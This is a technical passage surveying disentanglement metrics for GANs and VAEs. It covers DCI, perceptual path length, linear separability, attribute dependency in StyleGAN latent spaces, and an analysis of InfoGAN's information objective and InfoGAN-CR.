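Joshi and colleagues found that correlated factors lower the DCI disentanglement score even when the code separates them correctly, and that codes with more dimensions than factors distort the score. Random codes scored higher as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of images. These results matter for StyleGAN's large latent spaces, such as S, which has 9,088 dimensions. Locatello and colleagues trained DCI's predictors on 10,000 images, which is ample for the ten-dimensional codes they studied but would provide only about 1.1 images per dimension in S.

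### Axes or directions

All these scores except informativeness and explicitness compare factors with individual code dimensions, so rotating a perfect code can greatly lower its score. Chen, Li and colleagues intended this, because they believed that a disentangled model should have only one latent variable related to each factor. Carbonneau and colleagues believed instead that a good score should detect separate factors however the code is rotated.

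A score that compares individual latent axes with known factors is a fair test of InfoGAN's codes. In StyleGAN's W space, a low score could mean either that the factors are mixed or that they lie along directions other than the axes.

One remedy is to find the latent directions before computing the score. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a set of directions for VAEs, projects the codes onto them and then computes MIG. It changes the FactorVAE score in a similar way. Eastwood and Williams had considered using the known factors to find the best rotation, but decided against it because those factors would not be available when the model is in use. Finding a direction with labels shows that the information is available along a straight line, but not that the model identified the direction without them.

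### Scoring the generator

The scores so far evaluate an encoder. Its inputs are usually real images, so it can score well even if the generator's code has no effect on the images the generator produces.

To score control separately, Nie and colleagues used the network mentioned earlier that they had trained on all the labels, which they called an oracle encoder. They gave the generator random factor codes $c$ and used the oracle to estimate the factors $\hat c$ in the resulting images. If the oracle is accurate, any mismatch between $c$ and $\hat c$ is the generator's fault. Their first score, MIG-gen, applies the gap to these pairs:

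$$\text{MIG-gen} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(\hat c_k)}\left( I(\hat c_{j_k}; c_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(\hat c_j; c_k) \right)$$

Here $\hat c_{j_k}$ is the estimated factor that shares the most information with the input $c_k$. A high score means that each input affects one factor much more than any other. MIG-gen measures the gap between factors for a given input, whereas ordinary MIG measures the gap between code dimensions for a given factor. An input that controlled two factors equally would therefore score 0 on MIG-gen.

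The second score, L2-gen, is the average distance between the two codes over $N$ generated images, and lower is better:

$$\text{L2-gen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat c^{(n)} - c^{(n)} \right\rVert_2$$

L2-gen also measures whether each input controls its intended factor. If a generator used its size input for rotation and its rotation input for size, its MIG-gen score could still be perfect, but its L2-gen score would be poor. This makes L2-gen suitable for models trained with some labels. It would be an unfair test of InfoGAN, because nothing in InfoGAN's training specifies which code should control which factor, or in which direction.

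The earlier robot arm example, in which factors could still be read from images fairly well but control over them collapsed, used MIG and MIG-gen. Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment on Falcor3D, a set of rendered images of a living room with changing lights and camera positions, using labels for 0.5% of the images. When they removed the loss term that ties the generator's images to its code, MIG, which scores the encoder, barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.68, but MIG-gen fell from 0.75 to 0.03 and L2-gen rose from 0.21 to 1.10.

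Both scores depend on the oracle, which was trained on real images and may mislabel generated ones that look different. A blurred or distorted object could then count as poor control. Training the oracle also requires labels for every factor, which usually only synthetic datasets provide.

In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) try to measure disentanglement without labels. They vary one dimension of a VAE's code at a time, measure how much each output value (each pixel, for an image) changes, and combine the results into a single index of how separate the dimensions' effects are. The index agreed well with scores based on known factors in their experiments, but separate factors can affect the same pixels. In dSprites, size, shape and rotation all change many of the same pixels, so even a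 perfect generator's controls would have overlapping effects.

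## Scores for photographs, where the factors are unknown

FFHQ has no factor labels and StyleGAN has no encoder, so researchers cannot apply the scores above directly to StyleGAN's faces. Karras and colleagues devised two scores that avoid both problems. Perceptual path length measures how smoothly the image changes as the latent code moves. Linear separability measures how well flat boundaries in latent space divide the images by attributes such as eyeglasses. Zhou and colleagues later proposed a topological score that also needs no encoder. Other researchers computed DCI on photographs by using classifier predictions in place of known factors.

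### Perceptual path length

Moving gradually from one latent code to another should turn one face gradually into another. In an entangled space, the path may take a detour, so that glasses appear halfway between two faces that have none. Path length is meant to detect such detours. For the latent space Z, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw two random inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the path between them.
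2. Generate the image at that point and another at $t + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is 0.0001.
3. Crop both images to the face, so that the background does not count.
4. Measure the perceptual distance $d$ between the crops and divide it by $\epsilon^2$.
5. Average the results over 100,000 samples.

The distance $d$ compares the responses of VGG16, an image-classification network, to the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. As a formula,

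$$l_Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\bigl(G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\; G(\text{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t+\epsilon))\bigr)\right]$$

where slerp moves along an arc, because StyleGAN normalises its inputs in Z. For W, the path is a straight line (lerp) between two outputs of the mapping network $f$, and the synthesis network $g$ makes the images:

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\bigl(g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t)),\; g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t+\epsilon))\bigr)\right]$$

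Despite its name, the score is closer to an average squared speed than to a length. The distance $d$ is quadratic, so a step twice as large gives about four times the distance. If a face turns at a steady speed of 1 along the whole path, the score is 1. If it stays still for the first half and turns at speed 2 for the second, it turns by the same total amount, but the score is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Sudden changes therefore raise the score, as detours do.

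Karras and colleagues also reported an endpoint version, which measures only at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. A straight line between two codes in W can cross a region that the mapping network leaves empty, such as long-haired men, and on which the synthesis network was not trained. Poor images from such regions worsen W's score in the full version. Z has no empty regions, so the two versions should agree for Z.

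### Linear separability

If a direction in latent space consistently controls eyeglasses, a flat boundary at right angles to it should separate the faces with glasses from those without. To label generated faces for this test, Karras and colleagues trained 40 classifiers, one for each CelebA attribute, on the high-resolution version of CelebA. They used the same classifiers for every generator.

For each attribute, they generated 200,000 images, classified them and discarded the half about which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a method that finds a flat boundary between two groups, to the remaining 100,000 latent codes. If $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which a code lies and $Y_i$ is the classifier's label for attribute $i$, the score is

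$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i | X_i)\right)$$

Each term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. A perfect score is 1. An attribute that half the faces have adds 0.20 nats if the boundary is right 95% of the time on each side, and 0.69 nats if the boundary is useless. An attribute that only 1% of the faces have adds at most 0.06 nats, so rare attributes hardly affect the score.

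The exponential also exaggerates differences. A score of 170 looks 16 times as bad as a score of 10.8, but the total uncertainties used to compute them are 5.1 and 2.4 nats, a ratio of about two.

### What StyleGAN's results show

All results below are for FFHQ, and lower is better in every column. Karras and colleagues gave one figure for each design, with no range over repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

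| Generator | Space | FID | Path length, full | Path length, endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, without noise | W | 4.88 | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based, with noise | W | 4.42 | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
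| Style-based, with noise and 90% style mixing | W | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, 1-layer mapping network | W | 4.60 | 219.9 | 209.4 | 6.81 |
| Style-based, 2-layer mapping network | W | 4.43 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 6.25 |

The two scores improved with different changes to the design, so either score alone would miss one of the improvements. Adding the mapping network and styles improved separability from 10.78 to 3.61 but slightly worsened the full path length, from 412.0 to 446.2. Adding noise inputs then reduced the full path length to 200.5 and left separability almost unchanged at 3.54.

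Karras and colleagues did not explain why noise has such a large effect on path length. One plausible reason is that, without noise inputs, the network has to produce details such as individual hairs from $w$. These details would then shift with every small step in W, and the shifts would add to the perceptual distance. If so, much of the drop in path length comes from fine texture and is weak evidence about whether pose and age have separate controls.

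Separability depends much more on the mapping network. Without one, the style-based generator scored 9.88, not much better than the traditional generator, and its score improved to 6.81, 6.25 and 3.79 with one, two and eight layers. Karras and colleagues wrote that greater depth generally improves path length too, but their figures barely support this. From two layers to eight, the full path length rose from 217.8 to 234.0, and the endpoint path length fell only from 199.9 to 195.9.

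Adding a mapping network also helped the traditional generator, whose separability in W was 6.52, but made its Z far worse on both scores. With a mapping network, training doesn't require Z to be disentangled, because the network can undo any entanglement before the codes reach the rest of the generator. Karras and colleagues took the worse scores in Z as an illustration that a GAN's input space can be arbitrarily entangled. W can therefore look better when compared with Z in the same StyleGAN than when compared with the Z of an ordinary GAN.

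### Flat boundaries and real faces

Separability tests each attribute on its own. If nearly all bearded faces in the data are men, one boundary can divide the faces almost perfectly by both beard and sex. Both attributes would then score well, although crossing the boundary would change them together. Discarding the half of the images classified with the least confidence also removes many borderline faces, which a flat boundary is most likely to put on the wrong side.

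Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, doubted that flat boundaries are enough to separate attributes. They used an encoder to place real faces in the W+ space of StyleGAN2, which gives each layer its own $w$, and fitted a linear classifier for each of the 40 CelebA attributes to 15,000 codes. Accuracy averaged 83.4% and ranged from 63.5% to 97.9% across attributes. They then used the labels to train a reversible transformation of W+, which raised the average to 91.3% and the minimum to 82.2%. A reversible transformation cannot add information, so the original codes must have held attribute information that flat boundaries missed.

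These figures are not directly comparable with StyleGAN's separability scores because Shukor and colleagues used real photographs, for which any encoder error lowers the accuracy. A classifier can also reach high accuracy on a rare attribute by always predicting that it is absent. Still, the results suggest that StyleGAN's low separability scores partly reflect favourable test conditions.

### Smoothness without separation

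Path length gives a perfect score of 0 to a latent dimension that changes nothing. *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection and adds that a smooth change may still involve several factors. If a face turns, ages and smiles at a steady rate along one path, the path is smooth but entangled.

If one rotates every code in W, as in the sceptics' argument, and lets the synthesis network undo the rotation, each straight path becomes another straight path with the same images in the same order, so the path length cannot change. Flat boundaries also stay flat, so separability doesn't change either. Both scores therefore suit the looser definition of disentanglement that Karras and colleagues adopted, in which factors may lie along any direction, but they cannot test the claim made for InfoGAN that each code controls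 one factor.

Later work often uses path length more narrowly, as a measure of smoothness. *The Hessian Penalty* (2020), which proposes a training penalty for disentangling GANs, reports path length because most other disentanglement scores need an encoder, but describes it as a measure of smoothness. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) uses it only to measure the smoothness of interpolation, and replaces random sampling with equal intervals along the path to make the calculation deterministic.

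Smoothness over tiny steps does not ensure that larger latent distances match perceptual ones. Shukor and colleagues took three faces at a time and compared which of two was closer to the third under each measure. Distance in W+ agreed with perceptual distance only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After their transformation, which they had also trained to match perceptual distances, agreement rose to 83%.

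Liu and colleagues instead proposed a score based on visible differences. They take a random code, set one dimension to its maximum and another to its minimum, and swap the two settings. The score is the average difference between the two resulting images, measured by a version of VGG fine-tuned on CelebA's attributes. On CelebA, InfoGAN scored 2.39 and their own model 2.77, where higher is better. A dimension that does nothing no longer gets a perfect score, but two dimensions that each change several factors can still score well if their effects look different. Liu and colleagues advised against using the score to compare models with different structures, because a blurry generator would score low even if it separated the factors well.

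Zhu and colleagues kept the idea of path length but measured it along individual axes. They began with a model of 3DShapes in which one code dimension controlled wall colour and another floor colour. When they rotated the axes, the total perceptual change along an axis was smallest where the axes lined up with the two colours. A diagonal axis changes both colours at once. They turned this observation into a score, traversal perceptual length (TPL), which adds up the changes along each dimension $i$:

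$$\text{tpl}_i = \mathbb{E}_{c} \sum_{c_i} d\bigl(G(c_{\setminus i},\, c_i),\; G(c_{\setminus i},\, c_i + 8/N)\bigr)$$

Here $c_i$ takes $N$ evenly spaced values between −4 and 4, while the other dimensions, $c_{\setminus i}$, stay fixed. TPL adds up the totals for all dimensions whose total exceeds a threshold, and lower is better.

Zhu and colleagues tested TPL on 1,800 VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites, where the factors are known. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.44 with DCI disentanglement and 0.49 with MIG. Many of the models it misjudged had captured only three of the five factors, which keeps the total low. Leaving out models with four or fewer active dimensions raised the correlations to 0.72 and 0.66. A user who doesn't know how many factors to expect would find it hard to choose such a cut-off.

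The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Zhu and colleagues tested InfoGAN on CelebA, adding a loss that encourages simple changes along each dimension lowered path length from 43.6 to 34.3 and TPL from 10.9 to 8.5. When they also confined each code's effect to part of the image, TPL fell further, to 8.1, but path length rose to 38.9. They concluded that aligning simple changes with the model's axes had made the model somewhat less smooth.

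TPL relies on the assumption that people's concepts correspond to the smallest perceptual changes. This held for most pairs of factors that Zhu and colleagues checked, but not for shape and size on 3DShapes. The perceptual distance also gave colour saturation a very low value on FFHQ, although the change was easy to see. Like path length, TPL favours generators that make blurry images.

### Smoothness as a training goal

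StyleGAN2 made smoothness, previously used as a score, part of the training objective. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues noticed that path length was related to image quality in ways that FID missed. They calculated it for individual images of cats by sampling around each image's latent code. The cats with the lowest path lengths looked well formed, and those with the highest were often badly broken. The researchers suspected that the generator improves its average output by stretching the regions of latent space that give good images, which squeezes bad images into small regions where the output changes quickly.

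This seems to conflict with the StyleGAN result described earlier, in which path length rose during training while FID improved. Karras and colleagues suggested that FID can improve without the shapes becoming more consistent because it relies on a classifier that responds more to texture than to shape. In their comparison on cats, snapshots of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 with the same FID of 8.53 had path lengths of 924 and 387.

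They could not simply train the generator to minimise path length, since it would then make the same image for every code. The penalty described earlier instead asks for a steady, non-zero change. To avoid computing the full matrix of derivatives $J_w$, they used the identity

$$J_w^T y = \nabla_w \bigl(g(w) \cdot y\bigr)$$

which needs only one ordinary backward pass through the network. They also applied the penalty only in some rounds of training, because it is expensive to compute.

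On FFHQ, the penalty lowered path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and left FID almost unchanged (from 4.38 to 4.34). On photographs of cars, path length fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. Karras and colleagues saw this as a trade-off in datasets with less structure than FFHQ. The penalty also made the generator smoother, which made it much easier to find the code behind a generated image.

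Other changes had comparable effects on path length. Replacing AdaIN with demodulation had already lowered it from 212.1 to 175.4 on FFHQ, without a penalty on path length. In a comparison of network designs, connections that carry each resolution's output directly to the final image cut path length from 265 to 169, while FID stayed at about 4.3. Enlarging the networks later raised path length from 124.5 to 145.0 but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.84.

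These numbers cannot be compared with those in the first StyleGAN paper, because the StyleGAN2 paper measured whole images instead of face crops. The original StyleGAN scored 195.9 at path endpoints with the crop and 212.1 without it. Path length also varies greatly with the subject, and the original StyleGAN scored 1,484.5 on cars. A lower path length on faces than on cars therefore does not mean that the face model is less entangled.

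### DCI with classifiers

Wu and colleagues instead used classifiers to supply the missing factors. They generated 500,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, recorded the codes behind each one in Z, W and S, and ran 40 CelebA classifiers on the images. They kept the 31 attributes that were present in more than 5% but less than 95% of the faces. For each attribute, they selected the 2% of faces with the strongest signs of it and the 2% with the weakest, then used half of the selected faces to train DCI's predictors and half to test them.

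Alaluf and colleagues repeated the test on two StyleGAN3 models, one trained on aligned faces, which are upright and centred in the image, and the other on unaligned faces. Higher is better for all three scores, including informativeness, which is measured here as accuracy.

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
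| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

S scores best and Z worst in all three generators. The gap between Z and W agrees with StyleGAN's separability results, although DCI tests individual dimensions and separability tests directions. W was more entangled in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2. This fits the finding that a deeper mapping network improves separability, since StyleGAN3's is shallower, but the two designs differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

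The gap between W and S is in how well the attributes line up with single dimensions, and StyleGAN's design gives no reason to expect that alignment in W. Informativeness is nearly the same in both, so an attribute is about as easy to predict from one as from the other.

S's larger number of dimensions may also have raised its score. The predictors for each attribute were trained on 10,000 faces, or about 20 per dimension in W but only 1.1 in S. Joshi and colleagues found that having few examples per dimension can inflate DCI.

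A second comparison by Wu and colleagues partly addresses this concern. W+ has slightly more dimensions than S, yet it scored 0.54 for disentanglement against 0.63 for S on the same images. For W+, however, they gave each layer an unrelated random code, which made the faces less natural. Alaluf and colleagues declined to repeat this comparison on StyleGAN3 because they thought the classifiers would be unreliable on such images. The score for S also fell from 0.75 to 0.63 when the images and the set of attributes changed, so differences of that size between separate studies mean little.

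### Attribute dependency

DCI tests whether a code predicts an attribute, but a person editing a photograph needs to know what else will change. Wu and colleagues introduced attribute dependency to measure this. They start with faces that show little of a target attribute $t$, such as grey hair, and edit each one until the target classifier's output has changed by a set amount. They then measure how far the outputs for the other attributes have moved:

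$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in classifier $i$'s raw output, $\sigma(l_i)$ is that output's standard deviation over many generated faces, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. A stricter version, max-AD, uses the largest change instead of the average. Lower scores are better for both. Every method has to change the target attribute by the same amount, so none can score well just by making weak edits.

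Wu and colleagues compared single dimensions of S with two methods that find directions in W: the flat boundaries of Shen and colleagues, and GANSpace, which uses the directions in which the codes vary most. They edited 3,000 faces for each of three attributes: gender, grey hair and lipstick. The single dimensions of S had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength of edit. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network.

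All three methods had a control for each of the three attributes. In a wider search of S, Wu and colleagues found a clean single-dimension control for 16 of 26 attributes. They found none for the other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", which they noted are correlated with other features in FFHQ. For example, wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own control, but changing a person's apparent age required changing several dimensions together.

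The classifiers' own entanglement also affects the measure. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could fail to recognise lipstick on a man, and their grey-hair classifier could fail to recognise grey hair on a woman. They used changes in the raw output because these followed the visible change better than the classifier's yes-or-no answer. Even so, a perfect edit to grey hair could make a face look older and change the output of the classifier for "young", so a value above zero does not prove that the edit was entangled. The measure is more useful for ranking methods on the same attribute than for judging one method alone. It also misses any change that no classifier covers.

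### Editing without straight directions

Better scores for W do not always lead to better edits. In *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Decoder-Based Generative Model's Latent Space*, Mitcheff, Khan and Czajka (2025) trained a version of StyleGAN2 on close-up images of irises and edited pupil size, iris size, the ratio of the two, and sharpness. They found no significant difference between Z and W in image quality or in how well the edits preserved the eye's identity. In both spaces, 98% of the edited images scored above 70 on a standard quality scale for iris images. W's only advantage was that edits reached their target faster.

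Their method explains much of this result. Shen and colleagues move a code along one fixed direction, so their method depends on factors that follow straight lines. Mitcheff and colleagues recalculate the best direction at every step, for up to 30 steps, so the path can curve with the factor. They also penalise any change in the features that identify the eye. These corrections make their method less dependent on a disentangled space.

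The study covers one kind of image and a few measurable properties, so it does not contradict the DCI results for faces. W also did not isolate every property of the iris. When Mitcheff and colleagues changed sharpness, the shape of the iris changed too, and they had to add another penalty to keep the shape fixed.

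## Whether the information objective does the separating

Chen and colleagues credited InfoGAN's reward for mutual information with separating the factors, but most of their evidence was latent traversals judged by eye. When other researchers scored the model, it came first in one comparison and well behind VAEs in another. The reward was the same both times, so something else must affect how well the factors separate.

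### Two early verdicts

Eastwood and Williams used 3DTeapots, a set of rendered teapots that vary in horizontal viewing angle, elevation, and amounts of red, green and blue. Each model had ten code variables, and InfoGAN had no separate noise. InfoGAN scored highest. When they used lasso to predict the factors, its disentanglement was 0.75, against 0.67 for a standard VAE, and its completeness was 0.72, against 0.62. With a random forest, β-VAE had nearly the same disentanglement as InfoGAN (0.90 against 0.91), but its completeness was clearly lower (0.76 against 0.87).

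InfoGAN's codes were less informative, however. The random forest's prediction error was 0.13 for InfoGAN and about 0.10 for the VAEs. On red teapots seen from above, a combination that Eastwood and Williams had left out of training, the error rose to 0.31 for InfoGAN but only to about 0.15 for the VAEs.

In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih reached the opposite conclusion on dSprites. They gave InfoGAN four continuous codes and one three-way code, and tried many reward weights, noise sizes and learning rates, with ten random seeds for each setting. They called the scores "disappointingly low". In their best run, the model learned only size. Neither five continuous codes nor a larger network did better. Their own model, FactorVAE, a VAE with an added penalty on dependence between its code numbers, averaged about 0.82 on the FactorVAE score at its best setting.

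Both pairs of researchers replaced InfoGAN's original loss with the Wasserstein version, in which the discriminator gives each image an unbounded score and is penalized if that score changes too steeply. The adversarial loss therefore cannot explain their disagreement. But they used different datasets, and Eastwood and Williams used much deeper networks than Kim and Mnih. Kim and Mnih suspected that InfoGAN was sensitive to network design, which they said would be a weakness compared with VAEs.

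Their tests on MNIST pointed to another weakness. When they held fixed the code that $Q$ estimated for a digit and varied the noise, the digit itself often changed. The reward makes the code recoverable from the image but does not stop the noise from controlling the same factors.

### The same objective with steadier training

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR*, argued that poor training had caused the low scores. They started from a FactorVAE score of 0.59 for InfoGAN on dSprites. Kim and Mnih had plotted their scores without stating this number, and Lin and colleagues credit it in their notes to a 2018 draft of *IB-GAN* by Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2021). The table gives its spread as ±0.70, which must be a misprint, probably for 0.07, because a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.59 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.49. The 0.59 is plausible, since Jeon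 and colleagues later trained their own InfoGAN and got 0.61.

Lin and colleagues kept the information reward and changed the rest of the training:

- They went back from the Wasserstein loss to the original GAN loss.
- They added spectral normalisation to the discriminator. This divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch its input, so the discriminator's output cannot change too sharply.
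- They set the discriminator's learning rate to twice the generator's. In Kim and Mnih's search, the discriminator never learned faster than the generator.
- They used five continuous codes and no discrete one.

The score rose to 0.83, averaged over 12 runs. Lin and colleagues later noticed that runs occasionally failed badly, so they trained 50 new models and reported 0.82, with a standard error of 0.01. That matches FactorVAE's score, and they concluded that it was a misconception that InfoGAN is inferior.

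The result shows that training choices matter a great deal, but not which ones, because Lin and colleagues made the changes together. Their $Q$ also had one output for each continuous code, while Kim and Mnih's had two, presumably a mean and a spread. This difference appears only in the tables of network layers. Spectral normalisation also applied to $Q$, which shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it may have changed the effect of the information reward.

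Lin and colleagues also helped InfoGAN by giving it exactly as many codes as dSprites has factors, while FactorVAE had ten, and by using the known factors to choose its settings, as they did for every model they trained. Kim and Mnih had found on MNIST that a third continuous code made InfoGAN put more of the digit's identity into the continuous codes. VAEs are less sensitive to the number of codes because they can leave surplus ones unused.

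### What a fixed variance adds to the objective

A code that thoroughly mixes the factors of variation can carry as much information as one that separates them, so Lin and colleagues looked for the source of InfoGAN's separation in how people implement the information reward.

With continuous codes, the reward has no upper limit. If $Q$ can choose its own standard deviations, the generator can make one code ever easier to recover while $Q$ shrinks that code's standard deviation towards zero, and $\log Q$ then grows without bound. According to Lin and colleagues, InfoGAN avoids this by fixing every standard deviation at 1, although the 2016 paper describes a network that learns them. Eastwood and Williams also fixed them at 1 to keep training stable. For $k$ codes, $\log Q(c|x)$ then reduces to $-\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{k} (c_i - \mu_i(x))^2$ plus a constant. The best estimate $\mu_i(x)$ is $\nu_i(x)$,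 the average of $c_i$ over all the codes that could have produced the image. Substituting it into the lower bound $L_I$ gives

$$\max_Q L_I = I(c;x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(c|x)}{\prod_i N(c_i;\, \nu_i(x), 1)}\right]$$

where $N(c_i; \nu_i(x), 1)$ is a normal density with mean $\nu_i(x)$ and variance 1. Lin and colleagues call the last term an implicit bias. It is the average divergence between the true distribution of codes for an image and a set of independent normal distributions of fixed width. As an image reveals its code more and more exactly, the mutual information and the bias both grow without limit, but their difference stays finite. In effect, the generator's reward is for a small squared error in the recovered code.

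Lin and colleagues regarded this bias as necessary for stable training and warned that it might have unintended effects on disentanglement. They did not show that it favours separate factors, and for normally distributed codes it cannot. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$\lVert Rc - R\mu \rVert^2 = \lVert c - \mu \rVert^2$$

so a generator that rotates its codes before using them gets exactly the same reward, and the last layer of $Q$ can undo the rotation.

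Other forms of $Q$ can behave differently. Suppose two normally distributed codes control one factor each, and $Q$ recovers them with independent errors of variance 0.01 and 0.25. If the generator rotates the codes by 45 degrees, each code's error variance becomes 0.13 and the errors become correlated. The table gives the highest achievable average of $\log Q$ in both cases, omitting constants shared across each row. $S$ is the covariance matrix of the errors.

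| Form of $Q$ | Quantity rewarded | One factor per code | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent codes, variances fixed at 1 | $-\frac12 \sum_i S_{ii}$ | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Independent codes, learned variances | $-\frac12 \sum_i \ln S_{ii}$ | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| Full covariance matrix, learned | $-\frac12 \ln \det S$ | 3.00 | 3.00 |

InfoGAN's information objective favours a generator that separates the factors only if the approximate posterior treats the codes as independent and learns a variance for each, and only if some factors are easier to recover than others. Fixing the variances stabilises training but removes this preference.

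InfoGAN's codes are uniform, however, so the squared error itself weakly favors keeping the factors separate. A map that mixes uniform codes while preserving their distribution has to squeeze some parts of the square of codes and stretch others. Where it halves distances in one direction and doubles them in the other, a small error of variance $\delta^2$ in each direction becomes $4\delta^2$ and $\delta^2/4$, which raises the total from $2\delta^2$ to $4.25\delta^2$. If $Q$ recovers both codes equally well, only maps that swap or flip the codes avoid this increase, and these leave the factors separate. But the advantage shrinks as training reduces the errors, and it vanishes if $Q$ recovers the codes perfectly.

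Lin and colleagues also tried a $Q$ with a full covariance matrix. They trained an ordinary InfoGAN on dSprites for 25 epochs (passes through the data), then continued with either the usual $Q$ or the new one. With the new $Q$, the FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, chance level for five factors. Training then stopped early because the covariance matrix had become singular, meaning $Q$ assigned zero variance to some combination of codes. This confirms that the unlimited reward is a practical problem. The experiment gives little evidence about whether treating the codes as independent separates the factors, because the new $Q$ both allowed correlations and learned its variances. A $Q$ with independent codes and learned variances would have tested that.

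### Rewarding distinct changes

Since the information reward does not ask for separate factors, Lin and colleagues added a term that comes closer to doing so. Their contrastive regulariser uses pairs of generated images:

1. Pick one of the $k$ codes at random and call its index $I$.
2. Draw two sets of codes that share the value of $c_I$ and differ at random in all the others.
3. Generate an image from each set.
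4. Show both images to a new network, $H$, which gives each code a probability of being the shared one.

The generator and $H$ both train to make the correct answer more probable, and the full objective is

$$\min_{G,H}\max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda I(c; G(z,c)) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log H_I(x, x')\bigr]$$

where $H_I(x,x')$ is the probability that $H$ gives to the correct code and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. With five codes, the average of $\log H_I$ is −1.61 if $H$ guesses evenly, and 0 if it is always certain and right. The task is easy if one code controls size and another controls rotation, because the two images then match in one visible property.

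Lin and colleagues tested the term by taking a trained InfoGAN and continuing to train it with and without the term. The FactorVAE score jumped soon after they added it, which is good evidence that the term caused the gain. The next table compares their models on two datasets. The dSprites scores for the InfoGAN models are averages over 50 runs.

| Model | dSprites: FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG | 3DTeapots: FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
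|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| InfoGAN, steadier training | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The regulariser improved all six scores, although the gain in FactorVAE score on the teapots was within the margin of error. The table also weakens the claim that more stable training brought InfoGAN level with FactorVAE. On dSprites, InfoGAN matches FactorVAE on the FactorVAE score, which can be high even when codes blend factors, but its MIG is only half of FactorVAE's. Even InfoGAN-CR scores slightly below FactorVAE on DCI and MIG on that dataset.

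In principle, the new term does not determine the axes either. If a generator mixes its codes reversibly, a sufficiently powerful $H$ could recover both sets of codes and identify which value they share, so the mixed generator could get the full reward too. The regulariser presumably works because $H$ and its training have an inductive bias that makes a shared size or position much easier to detect than a shared combination of the two.

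The design of the pairs also matters. On MNIST, Lin and colleagues tried four ways of constructing them, with eight runs each, and judged by eye whether digit, rotation and width had separated. All eight runs succeeded when the two images shared one code and the same noise, but only two did when the images shared all codes but one and had different noise.

Lin and colleagues also tried exchanging penalties between VAEs and GANs. Adding the contrastive term to FactorVAE made no visible difference, and adding FactorVAE's penalty on dependent codes to InfoGAN-CR lowered its score. Each test used only a few runs, but the results suggest that a term that helps a VAE separate factors may not help a GAN. InfoGAN-CR also remained sensitive to $\lambda$, which they acknowledged as a weakness, and large values of $\alpha$ reduced image quality.

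### Choosing a model without labels

All of these scores depend on settings chosen using the known factors, which would be unavailable for photographs. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed ModelCentrality, a way to choose among trained models without labels. They assumed that models that separate the factors well resemble one another, while those that separate them badly each mix them differently.

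To compare models $i$ and $j$, the method generates images with model $j$ and treats $j$'s codes as if they were the true factors. It then computes the FactorVAE score of model $i$'s encoder on those images and calls it $A_{ij}$. After repeating this in both directions for every pair of $N$ models, it picks the model with the highest average:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{A_{ij} + A_{ji}}{2}$$

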